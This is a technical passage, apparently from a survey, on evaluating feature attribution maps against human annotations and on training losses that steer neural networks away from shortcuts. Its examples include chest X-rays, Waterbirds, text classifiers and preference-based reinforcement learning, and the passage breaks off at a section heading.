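Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. Using only image labels, they trained networks to detect findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images as a reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again so the maps' scores could be compared with a human score. This second group also marked the most representative point of each finding for the pointing game.

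Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its pointing accuracy was 29.4% below. The comparison favored the maps by leaving out images in which the network had missed the finding.

Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'. The map's low resolution probably explains part of this. It has 14 by 14 cells and the X-ray is about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 140 pixels in each direction.

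Grad-CAM can miss the region people marked even when the network detects the finding well. For medical devices such as tubes, the network ranked an X-ray with a device above one without it 96.9% of the time, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

Even between the two groups of radiologists, the highest average IoU was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart. In *REFLACX*, radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92, so radiologists agree much better on where the organs are than on where a disease ends. For consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, the radiologists' chosen points fell inside the reference outline only 51% of the time, and Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than theirs. A coarse patch can match an uncertain border better than another expert's careful outline does, so although agreement between people is a practical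 ceiling for these scores, a map can exceed it.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) used the same test images to evaluate a network that makes attribution methods unnecessary. The network cuts the X-ray into 64 patches, computes a raw score for each patch separately, and averages the scores, so each patch contributes exactly its score divided by 64. The raw map shows these patch scores, and the scaled map multiplies them by the network's probability for the finding. The paper compared this network with an ordinary one, EfficientNetV2-S, using Grad-CAM and two related methods for attribution. The two networks classified about equally well.

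| Map | Pointing game | IoU, correct detections only | IoU, errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.485 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.049 |
| Radiologists | 0.814 | – | – |

The ranking of the methods again depends on the score. MedicalPatchNet scores highest in the pointing game, and Grad-CAM++ has the highest IoU on correct detections. When errors are included, MedicalPatchNet has the highest IoU, because a highlighted region on an X-ray without the finding then counts as zero. Wienholt and colleagues consider this the most clinically relevant version of IoU. Eigen-CAM draws the same map for every finding in an image, so it can't explain why the network reported one finding and not another, yet its IoU on correct detections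 is close to Grad-CAM's.

The table shows that the gap to radiologists remains even when the map divides the score exactly. Because it compares two networks as well as several methods, it doesn't show which method makes better maps.

### Highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues ran a similar comparison for text, using networks built on BERT, a language model from 2018. They scored attention weights, input gradients and LIME by the area under the precision–recall curve. The reference is the score that random numbers get, because that score rises with the fraction of words that people marked.

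| Dataset and task | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (positive or negative) | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| FEVER (is a claim supported?) | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI (does a sentence follow?) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |

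The best method on CoS-E scored 0.606, the highest number in the table, but this was only slightly above random. In four of the 15 comparisons, the method scored below random.

They also tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the network's probability for its answer fell. On movie reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, the order of the three methods on this test was exactly the reverse of their order by agreement with people. Deleting LIME's top words had the largest effect, although LIME agreed least with people, while attention had the smallest effect and agreed most. On e-SNLI, LIME was best on both measures. So the order of methods by agreement with people doesn't reliably predict their order by effect on the network.

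Other models in the benchmark first select some of the words and then answer from those words alone. One version learned the selection from human highlights and another learned it only from the labels. Training on highlights raised the F1 score for matching human highlights from 0.379 to 0.692 on e-SNLI, but lowered it from 0.322 to 0.285 on movie reviews. Performance at predicting the labels hardly changed on either dataset. People scored 0.799 on both datasets, which is somewhat too high because each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own vote.

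### Whether the maps help people

A map might be useful to people even if it matches a mask poorly, or useless even if it matches well. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay people. Each participant saw photographs with the label and confidence that a classifier, ResNet-34, had given them, and decided whether each label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of four aids:

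- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the classifier's answer
- a map from a separate network that highlights whatever object stands out, without reference to the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

Nguyen and colleagues had also planned to use input gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

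| Aid | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These test sets contained an unusually large share of images that the classifier got wrong, including some that Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool it. The maps helped more on unaltered ImageNet photographs in their normal proportions, where participants who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time and those with maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the map that doesn't depend on the classifier helped about as much, so participants may have benefited from having the object pointed out rather than from learning about the classifier.

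On unaltered photographs of dogs, people shown attribution maps did worse than a simple rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.5, which was right 81.1% of the time. Most participants didn't know the breeds, and highlighting the dog doesn't help people identify its breed. In a smaller test, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%).

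Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether maps with better scores helped people more. They correlated participants' accuracy on each image with the map's IoU, its pointing game result and a third score that counts a hit when a box drawn around the highlighted area has an IoU above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. In every other combination of method and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

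This is good evidence that the scores are a poor stand-in for usefulness in this task. But the test included only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right response was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore don't measure whether a well-placed map could help people notice a classifier's mistake, or whether a badly placed one could warn them of it.

### What a low score can mean

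When a map matches its mask poorly, the network may be using the wrong evidence. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* shows a network that highlights a faucet instead of a sink, because the two usually appear together. Wienholt and colleagues describe an X-ray on which the networks wrongly detected a collapsed lung, and all four kinds of map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition.

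But a low score may instead come from a poor map. Saporta and colleagues consider the worst case to be that people reject a sound network because of a poor map, and they say their results can't distinguish a poor map of a sound network from a faithful map of a poor one. Both cases occur in the two-input example when the mask covers the object. The object-only network ignores the background, yet its RISE map is (1,0.5), which gives an energy share of only 0.67. The background-only network has a Shapley map of (0,1), and its energy share of 0 correctly reflects that it ignores the object.

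Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures only from a letter R or L printed on the X-ray. One attribution method highlights the letter, and another highlights bones at random. The random method sometimes highlights a fracture, so it gets the higher score, although only the first method shows that the network relies on the letter.

The marking can also leave out legitimate evidence or include more than the diagnosis needs. To mark an enlarged heart, radiologists outline or point to the whole organ. Attribution maps often highlight its edges, which is reasonable because the position of the edges shows that the heart is enlarged. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 97.2% of the time, compared with only 26.9% for the peak of MedicalPatchNet's raw map. Some of that gap may exist because the radiologists marked the heart and the map highlighted its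 edges, not because the network made a mistake.

A mask and a map can also correspond to different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between why a network predicted "husky" and why it predicted "husky" rather than "Shih Tzu". The texture of the fur may explain the second, but it has little to do with why the network classified the animal as a dog rather than a cat. An outline of the whole dog is the same for all of these questions, so a map that correctly highlights the fur gets a low IoU.

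## The case for correcting the map with human annotations

Many different rules can fit the same training labels, and people who favour attribution supervision think annotation masks can determine which one a network learns. Gao and colleagues argue that in fields such as medical imaging, masks provide much more information to guide training than labels do. A radiologist who diagnoses cancer on a scan can also outline the suspicious area.

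Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. They note that ordinary constraints on a network, such as keeping its weights small, don't ensure this when the training data contain a misleading cue.

A smooth version of the two-input example shows that small weights can even favour the wrong network. Let the probability that the object is present be

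p = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 4), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Again x1 is the object, x2 is the background, and the training data contain only (1,1), labelled 1, and (0,0), labelled 0.

| Weights (w1, w2) | p at (1,1) | p at (0,0) | p at (0,1), background alone | Label loss, both examples | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 32 |
| (8,0) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 64 |
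| (0,8) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.036 | 64 |

All three networks have the same label loss. A penalty on squared weights favours (4,4), which uses both inputs and predicts neither label over the other when given only a background. Choosing the intended network, (8,0), requires outside information, such as a mask that marks x2 as irrelevant.

### The 2017 loss

Ross and colleagues build their loss from the input gradient, which should be zero for irrelevant values. They mark those values, take the derivatives there, square them so that positive and negative ones both count, and add the total to the label loss:

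total loss = label loss + λ1 · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ2 · Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the examples, d over the input values and k over the classes. A_nd is 1 if value d should be irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability of class k. The last term is the usual penalty on the weights θ.

The penalty uses the log probabilities of all classes added together, which worked best in practice. The algebra suggests a reason. With two classes, let s be the difference between their raw scores and p the probability of the first class. The gradient of p is ∂s/∂x times the factor p(1 − p) that causes saturation. For the log probabilities, the factor is different:

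gradient of log p + log(1 − p) = (1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x

At p = 0.982, p(1 − p) is 0.018 and 1 − 2p is −0.964. A penalty on the gradient of the probability would therefore almost disappear on examples that the network classifies confidently, while a penalty on the gradient of the log probabilities would keep nearly its full strength. The log-probability penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided and 1 − 2p is zero.

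In the smooth example, the penalty on the background is about 29.7 for the weights (4,4), 0 for (8,0) and 119 for (0,8). Unless λ1 is tiny, the network that uses only the object now has the lowest total loss of the three.

The loss is practical for several reasons. Each example has its own mask, because a feature may matter in one example and not in another. Examples without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so people don't have to annotate all the data. The loss discourages the model from using marked values but leaves them in the input, so masks can be imprecise and nobody has to choose replacement values.

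### Why it shrinks gradients outside the relevant region

The opposite approach would be to make the gradients large in the relevant region. Ross and colleagues decided against it because even a correct network should often have small gradients there, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

With weights (8,0), for example, the derivative of p with respect to the object is 2 at x1 = 0.5, where p is 0.5. At (1,1) it is only 0.14, because p is already close to 1. A loss that required a large derivative at (1,1) would make this correct network less confident. For an irrelevant input, by contrast, the right target for the derivative is zero everywhere.

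The approach still needs a nonzero gradient to shrink, and the clipped network f has a gradient of zero at its training inputs. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the network switches between answers, but they still regard these gradients as faithful descriptions of how the model behaves near a given input.

### Second derivatives

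To lower the penalty, gradient descent needs to know how it changes with each weight θ. For a single marked input value, the chain rule gives

∂/∂θ (∂s/∂x)² = 2 · (∂s/∂x) · (∂²s/∂θ∂x)

The last factor is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to a weight, whereas ordinary training needs only first derivatives. If the score is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x2 is the background, the derivative with respect to the background is w2 and the expression reduces to 2·w2, so the penalty acts like weight decay applied only to the background's weight. In a deep network, the software has to backpropagate through the backward pass that produced the gradient, which takes extra time and memory.

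Losses on Grad-CAM maps can avoid second derivatives. A Grad-CAM map multiplies feature maps by channel weights, and only the channel weights are gradients. *Learning from the Right Regions* kept the second derivatives for a convolutional network but treated the channel weights as constants for three transformers, so training could change the map only through the features. The maps moved towards the masks in all four networks. A penalty on the input gradient can't avoid second derivatives this way, because treating the gradient as a constant would leave nothing to train.

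### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers usually choose a setting like λ1 by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut, this procedure favors networks that use the shortcut.

Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ1 until the label loss and the penalty are roughly equal at the start of training. In their test, this range also gave the highest accuracy, and changing λ1 by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ1, the label loss became negligible and the network did no better than random guessing. For most of their experiments, the rule gave λ1 = 1,000.

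Dembinsky and colleagues chose the loss strength that gave the highest accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts. This shows the best a loss can achieve, but people who have no data free of the shortcut can't choose a strength this way.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

The 2017 experiments used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The images in the first dataset were 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, and two rules separated the classes perfectly. In class 1, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In class 2, neither was true.

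With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule, from many random starting points. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took around 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, when they were scattered at random, but only 50 when every training batch included some. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

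A mask that penalized every pixel except the corners also reduced the labelled data the network needed to reach 95% accuracy, from almost 10,000 examples to fewer than 100. A mask that marked only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when examples were few. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. A correct mask can therefore make training harder if the intended rule is the more complicated one.

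The second test used Decoy MNIST, in which each digit image has a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 0 had a white patch and a 9 had a dark one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, no patch | 98% | 96% |
| With the patch | 99.6% | 55% |
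| With the patch, and a penalty on it | – | about the same as with no patch |

A third test joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the iris columns were removed from the test data. When training included a penalty on those columns, accuracy was nearly identical with and without them.

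These results are good evidence for the view because they measure how the network behaves when the shortcut misleads or disappears, as well as what its map looks like. But the networks were small, and the researchers could mark the shortcuts exactly because they had planted them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that many correction methods depend on knowing the shortcut beforehand. Annotators can partly avoid this requirement by marking the object instead. A box around a bird marks everything outside it as irrelevant, including cues nobody has noticed, but it can't exclude a shortcut inside the box.

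### Four losses for comparing a map with a mask

Later researchers adapted the idea to other attribution methods and tasks, using HINT and SCR for questions about images and GradMask for medical scans. Rao and colleagues compared four losses that work with any differentiable attribution method. A, A⁺ and M again stand for the map, its positive part and the mask, and N is the number of cells. Â is the map divided by its largest absolute value, and Â⁺ is the positive part divided by its largest value.

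| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| L1 | (1/N) · Σ \|M − Â⁺\| |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | −(1/ΣM) · Σ M · log Â⁺ |
| RRR* | Σ (1 − M) · Â² |
| Energy | −Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺ |

RRR* extends the 2017 penalty to other kinds of map. It divides each map by its largest value so that a network can't lower the loss just by making the whole map fainter. The energy loss is the negative of the energy share.

The losses favour different maps. Maps A and B are the 4 by 4 maps from the comparison of scores. A puts most of its attribution in one relevant cell, while B covers the whole mask but spills outside it. The table adds three simpler maps. Lower values are better.

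| Map | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.20 | infinite | 0.06 | −0.8 |
| Map B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| One relevant cell, nothing else | 0.19 | infinite | 0 | −1 |
| The whole mask, evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Every cell in the image, evenly | 0.75 | 0 | 12 | −0.25 |

Cross-entropy ignores everything outside the mask, so a map that highlights the whole image gets the lowest possible loss, and nothing discourages the network from using a shortcut in the background. L1 and cross-entropy both favour maps that fill the mask, which makes sense if the mask outlines the evidence exactly, but not if it is a box that also contains background such as grass. With RRR* and the energy loss, a map that highlights a single cell inside the mask scores as well as one that fills it, so the network can use whichever part of the object is most informative.

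### What the masks changed on ordinary photographs

Rao and colleagues tested these losses on VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, two collections of photographs that often show several kinds of object. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and used bounding boxes as masks. Because an image can have several correct labels, they measured classification by F1 over the predicted labels. To save computation, they corrected the map for only one randomly chosen class per image at each training step.

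A network with a better map may have worse F1, so there was no single best network to report. For each combination of network, attribution method and loss, they trained with three penalty strengths and kept every version that no other version beat on F1, energy share and IoU together. On both datasets, the energy loss gave the best trade-offs between energy share and F1, and L1 usually gave the best trade-offs between IoU and F1. These results partly reflect training on the measures used for evaluation, most obviously with the energy loss, which optimizes the energy share directly.

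A more independent check used exact object outlines, which were available for some of the VOC test images. Within the boxes, networks trained with the energy loss placed a larger share of their attribution on the object than networks trained with L1. The energy loss was also less sensitive to imprecise boxes. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with the energy loss stayed nearly the same, while results with L1 became markedly worse.

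The type of network mattered too. B-cos networks, whose design makes the output an exact sum of contributions from the pixels, gave the best results for pixel-level maps. On VOC, one B-cos network reached an energy share of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%, while the highest energy share for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 of 69.0%.

Correcting the map took few annotations. With bounding boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the energy share rose by up to 23 points and F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Training on maps from a middle layer instead of the input gave similar gains and was 1.7 times as fast.

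### Waterbirds

Energy share on VOC shows that the maps changed, but testing for shortcuts requires images in which relying on the shortcut leads to wrong predictions. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. In the test images, each kind is equally likely to appear on either background.

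They trained B-cos networks with boxes on a random 1% of the training images and ran each experiment four times. They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the mask covered everything outside the box.

| Training | Bird: worst group | Bird: overall | Background: worst group | Background: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
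| Labels and L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Labels and energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

The worst group is waterbirds on land. The reversed task makes this experiment a good illustration of the view. Since bird and background always match in training, the two tasks have the same training labels and differ only in their masks. The masks moved the network towards the bird in one task and towards the background in the other, and accuracy improved in both.

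However, the correction is far from complete. Even with the energy loss, the network misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

### The usual cost in accuracy

Networks with better maps are often somewhat less accurate on ordinary test images. Rao and colleagues explain that the background remains informative when the test photographs resemble the training ones. A person in the picture makes a bicycle more likely, for example, and a network that has learned to ignore people can't use that clue.

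Some networks designed to make integrated gradients efficient to compute were exceptions, gaining 7.2 points in energy share and 1.4 points in F1. But there was generally a trade-off between the two, and supporters of the method should expect one. If the aim is to stop a network from using a shortcut that happens to work on the test set, a small drop in test performance may mean that the method succeeded. It could equally mean that the mask excluded useful evidence, and telling the two apart requires testing on data without the shortcut.

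### Correcting the network while it trains

So far, people have made the masks before training, without seeing what the network does. In interactive correction, a person reviews maps during training and responds to the mistakes that appear:

1. Train the network on the labels.
2. Select a few examples and compute the network's answers and attribution maps.
3. Have a person correct the label if it is wrong, and mark any highlighted part that should be irrelevant.
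4. Add the corrections to the training data or the loss, continue training, and repeat.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced CAIPI, an early method of this kind. When a network predicts the right label from the wrong evidence, a person marks that evidence, and CAIPI makes new training examples in which the marked part changes but the label stays the same, so the network can no longer rely on that part. CAIPI works with any attribution method and needs no gradients, though the paper suggests penalising input gradients as an alternative. The paper's user study found that seeing explanations can raise people's trust in a model, or lower it when appropriate.

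*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević et al., 2026) compared CAIPI, the 2017 penalty and a combination of the two. The networks classified the person in a photograph as male or female, and everything outside the person's outline counted as irrelevant. In each round, the researchers corrected five images, chosen either because the network's prediction was uncertain or because it was correct with over 90% confidence. For CAIPI, they made one, three or five copies of each image and altered the copies' backgrounds, for example by inverting the colours.

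They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the highlighted and outlined areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. The table shows some of their 22 correction runs.

| Correction | Images chosen | Dice score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.316 | 74.58% |
| CAIPI, one copy | unsure | 0.343 | 75.42% |
| CAIPI, five copies | confident | 0.502 | 66.10% |
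| 2017 penalty, best run | confident | 0.356 | 72.35% |
| Both, one copy, most accurate run | confident | 0.463 | 74.85% |

The penalty alone improved the maps only slightly and lowered accuracy in all four of its runs. Adding the altered copies improved the maps much more. The small gains in accuracy over the uncorrected network are not convincing, because the test set has only 257 images. The outlines also include clothing, so the corrections could not discourage reliance on people's clothes, which Satriani and colleagues consider one of the stereotypes at issue.

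*Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* (Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand, 2026) requires less work from the expert, who only marks points where the current map highlights something irrelevant. The method estimates the relevant region from these points. It matched or outperformed methods that had the full masks, with fewer interactions.

Choosing the images carefully also saves an expert's time. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) selects images on which the network is uncertain or its map misses the radiologist's region. It trains the network with a Dice loss between its Grad-CAM maps and the radiologist's regions.

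The interactive part of this work has mostly not been tested with people. Satriani and colleagues took their corrections from existing outlines, and Moazen and colleagues also simulated the expert. A real reviewer would tire, hesitate and sometimes mark the wrong place.

### Chest X-rays in 2026

Medical imaging suits the method because radiologists already mark findings, and because a network that relies on signs of one hospital's equipment in the images may fail at other hospitals. Two recent studies use VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists have drawn boxes around findings.

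Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks, each to detect one of seven conditions. Their loss is the fraction of the stronger half of the Grad-CAM map that falls outside the annotated boxes, so it doesn't require the map to fill a box.

Faruqui and Dubey mainly varied the score that Grad-CAM explains. Differences between the raw scores for "disease" and "no disease" gave better-placed maps than differences between probabilities, and the squared difference of raw scores was the most consistent. They attribute the weaker results with probabilities to saturation near 0 and 1. The raw score for "disease" alone gave poor maps.

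This choice had little effect on accuracy. In an example for fluid around the lungs, the corrected network's peak accuracy was about 1 point lower than the ordinary one's. Stronger penalties left the median accuracy roughly stable but lowered the mean slightly, so a few networks lost more accuracy than the rest. They also concentrated the maps inside the boxes but left more boxes with no highlighting. A doctor who wants every abnormality marked might therefore prefer a weaker penalty.

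*Learning from the Right Regions*, from October 2026, trains one network to detect 14 abnormalities at once. An X-ray may show several of them in different places, so the method computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each and compares it only with the boxes for that abnormality. It also averages the penalties within each abnormality before combining them, so that common abnormalities don't dominate.

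| Network | Energy share, labels only | Energy share, with penalty | F1, labels only | F1, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The energy share rose greatly, and most of the rise came with the weakest penalty tested, a tenth of the strength used in the table. F1 scores changed much less, with some rising and others falling. Each network was trained only once, so these small differences could be due to chance.

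The two studies show that the method works technically on current medical networks, including transformers, with little loss of accuracy. They give less support to the claim that the networks now use better evidence, because both trained and scored the maps with Grad-CAM and tested on images from the same collection. A test like Decoy MNIST, using X-rays with a known misleading shortcut, would check that claim more directly.

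### Text classifiers and small language models

Text needs a different kind of mask. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, argue that people can rarely call a word completely irrelevant, even a word like "the", but can easily point out words that support an answer. So they reverse the 2017 approach and put a condition on the relevant words:

total loss = label loss + λ · Σᵢ max(0, −Zᵢ·gᵢ)

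Zᵢ is 1 if word i supports the answer and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is the sum of the score's derivatives over the numbers in the word's vector. The penalty applies only when a marked word has a negative gᵢ. Any positive value avoids the penalty, so nobody has to decide how large a marked word's gradient should be. But the penalty doesn't stop the network from relying on unmarked words.

Ghaeini and colleagues tested the loss on detecting events in sentences and answering fill-in-the-blank questions. They took the marked words from existing labels, such as the word that names an event, and did not collect new annotations.

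| Dataset | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with penalty | Fall in detections without the marked words, labels only | The same fall, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (events) | 74.4% | 76.9% | 32.6% | 40.9% |
| ERE (events) | 83.1% | 84.0% | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| CBT-NE (missing names) | 75.5% | 76.5% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| CBT-CN (missing nouns) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 57.4% | 60.4% |

After the researchers deleted the marked words, the networks detected a smaller share of the positive examples. The last two columns show the size of this drop. It was larger in the corrected networks, so they did depend more on those words. The difference was modest, though, compared with the change in the gradients. Correction raised the share of marked words with a positive gradient at the input from about 50–60% to at least 98%.

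*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes two other methods for language that target the shortcut directly. Right for Better Reasons replaces input gradients with influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction. COMI locates shortcut words with methods such as LIME and reduces their weight. The paper groups the 2017 penalty with methods for shortcuts that are explicit inputs to the model, which a researcher can access directly.

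Highlighting words by hand is slow, so newer studies use a larger model instead. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognise what a user wants. It gives the larger Llama-3-8B the task and the list of possible answers, hides random words, and fits a linear function to the changes in the probability of the right answer. It then combines the coefficients, by averaging or another method, with maps from LIME and integrated gradients to form the target map. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and RoBERTa's own integrated gradients.

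Showing the larger model all the possible answers is meant to help it choose words that distinguish similar requests. For a question about an existing alarm, LIME may highlight "alarm", but "check" is more useful because "alarm" also appears in requests to set one.

With the full training data for Banking77, a set of banking questions, accuracy rose from 92.63% to 93.51%. The gain was much larger, from 70.29% to 84.97%, on questions altered to include misleading keywords from other categories, where relying on a shortcut would lead to errors. But the researchers used their own attribution method to find the misleading keywords, which may have favoured a network trained on that method's maps.

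### Preferences with marked explanations

The same idea applies when people compare behaviour instead of labelling images. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short clips of an agent and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each moment a reward r, with

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(Σr in clip 1) / (e^(Σr in clip 1) + e^(Σr in clip 2))

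The agent then learns to earn a high predicted reward. Each choice gives little information about which moments mattered, so many reward models can fit the same choices.

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets the person also mark the important moments. The method computes a SmoothGrad map of the reward model, adds up the absolute values within each moment, and penalises disagreement with the marks. Another term favours maps with few important moments. Karalus asks for marks on whole moments because a robot's individual sensor readings would mean little to most people.

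The experiments used three simulated walking robots and a budget of 700 comparisons. With an error-free simulated teacher, average performance during training was higher with the marks for all three robots, but the difference was conclusive only for the Hopper. With teachers that made various human-like mistakes, the marks sped up learning in several cases. In the long run, agents earned the same reward with or without the marks, so the marks only helped them learn faster.

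Marking moments takes more effort than choosing a clip. Karalus expects faster learning to reduce total human work, but the experiments could not measure human effort because the teacher was a program whose marks came from integrated gradients on an already trained agent.

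## The case for training on attributions without human annotations

Supporters of attribution regularisation think a researcher can often recognise a bad map without knowing which parts of the input are relevant. If importance is scattered over the whole image, or changes completely when the image barely changes, something is probably wrong. They therefore train for general properties such as sparsity (most of the importance is on a few parts of the input), smoothness (neighbouring pixels have similar importance), or stability under small changes to the input.

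Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, justify this approach on practical grounds, since most datasets come with labels and nothing else. Annotators also may not know which features to mark. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out that people often can't say in advance which features matter, but may still know how the features relate to each other. For example, a biologist may not know which genes predict a drug's effect but still expect genes that work together to have similar importance.

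### Double backpropagation

The oldest loss of this kind is from the early 1990s. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted small changes in the input to cause only small changes in the output. They added the squared input gradient of the label loss L to the loss itself:

total loss = L + λ · Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

Ross and colleagues note that their annotated loss becomes a penalty of this kind if the mask marks every input value as irrelevant. A network can't ignore every input and still fit the labels, so the penalty only limits how sharply the network's output changes near the training examples.

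Like the annotated loss, this one requires second derivatives, which is why the method is called double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, made by joining the forward and backward passes. Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the derivatives by hand. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) revived the method with modern software and reported consistent accuracy gains on image classification.

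*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids computing second derivatives. The method finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the image a short distance in that direction, and divides the rise in loss by the distance to approximate the length of the gradient. Because it treats the direction as fixed, it needs only two ordinary rounds of backpropagation.

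Adding noise to the training inputs can have a similar effect without computing an attribution map. *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization* proves that this amounts to adding a penalty term to the loss.

### Saliency guided training

Ismail and colleagues want irrelevant features to have gradients near zero. For each batch of training examples, their method works as follows:

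1. Compute the input gradient and rank the features by it.
2. Make a copy x̃ of each input in which something else replaces the k lowest-ranked features. Images get random values from the feature's range. In text, the nearest preceding high-ranked word replaces each low-ranked one, so the sentence keeps its length.
3. Run the network on both versions and update the weights to lower

total loss = label loss + λ · Σⱼ pⱼ(x) · log( pⱼ(x) / pⱼ(x̃) )

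Here pⱼ is the probability of class j. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The network therefore learns to produce the same output whatever the low-ranked features contain. Training uses the map only to choose which features to replace, so it doesn't need second derivatives.

The researcher has to choose k to suit the data. k can be large for MNIST digits because most of their pixels are uninformative background. The method also doubles the memory needed, and on CIFAR-10 each pass through the data took about 75 seconds instead of 24.

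### Attribution priors and expected gradients

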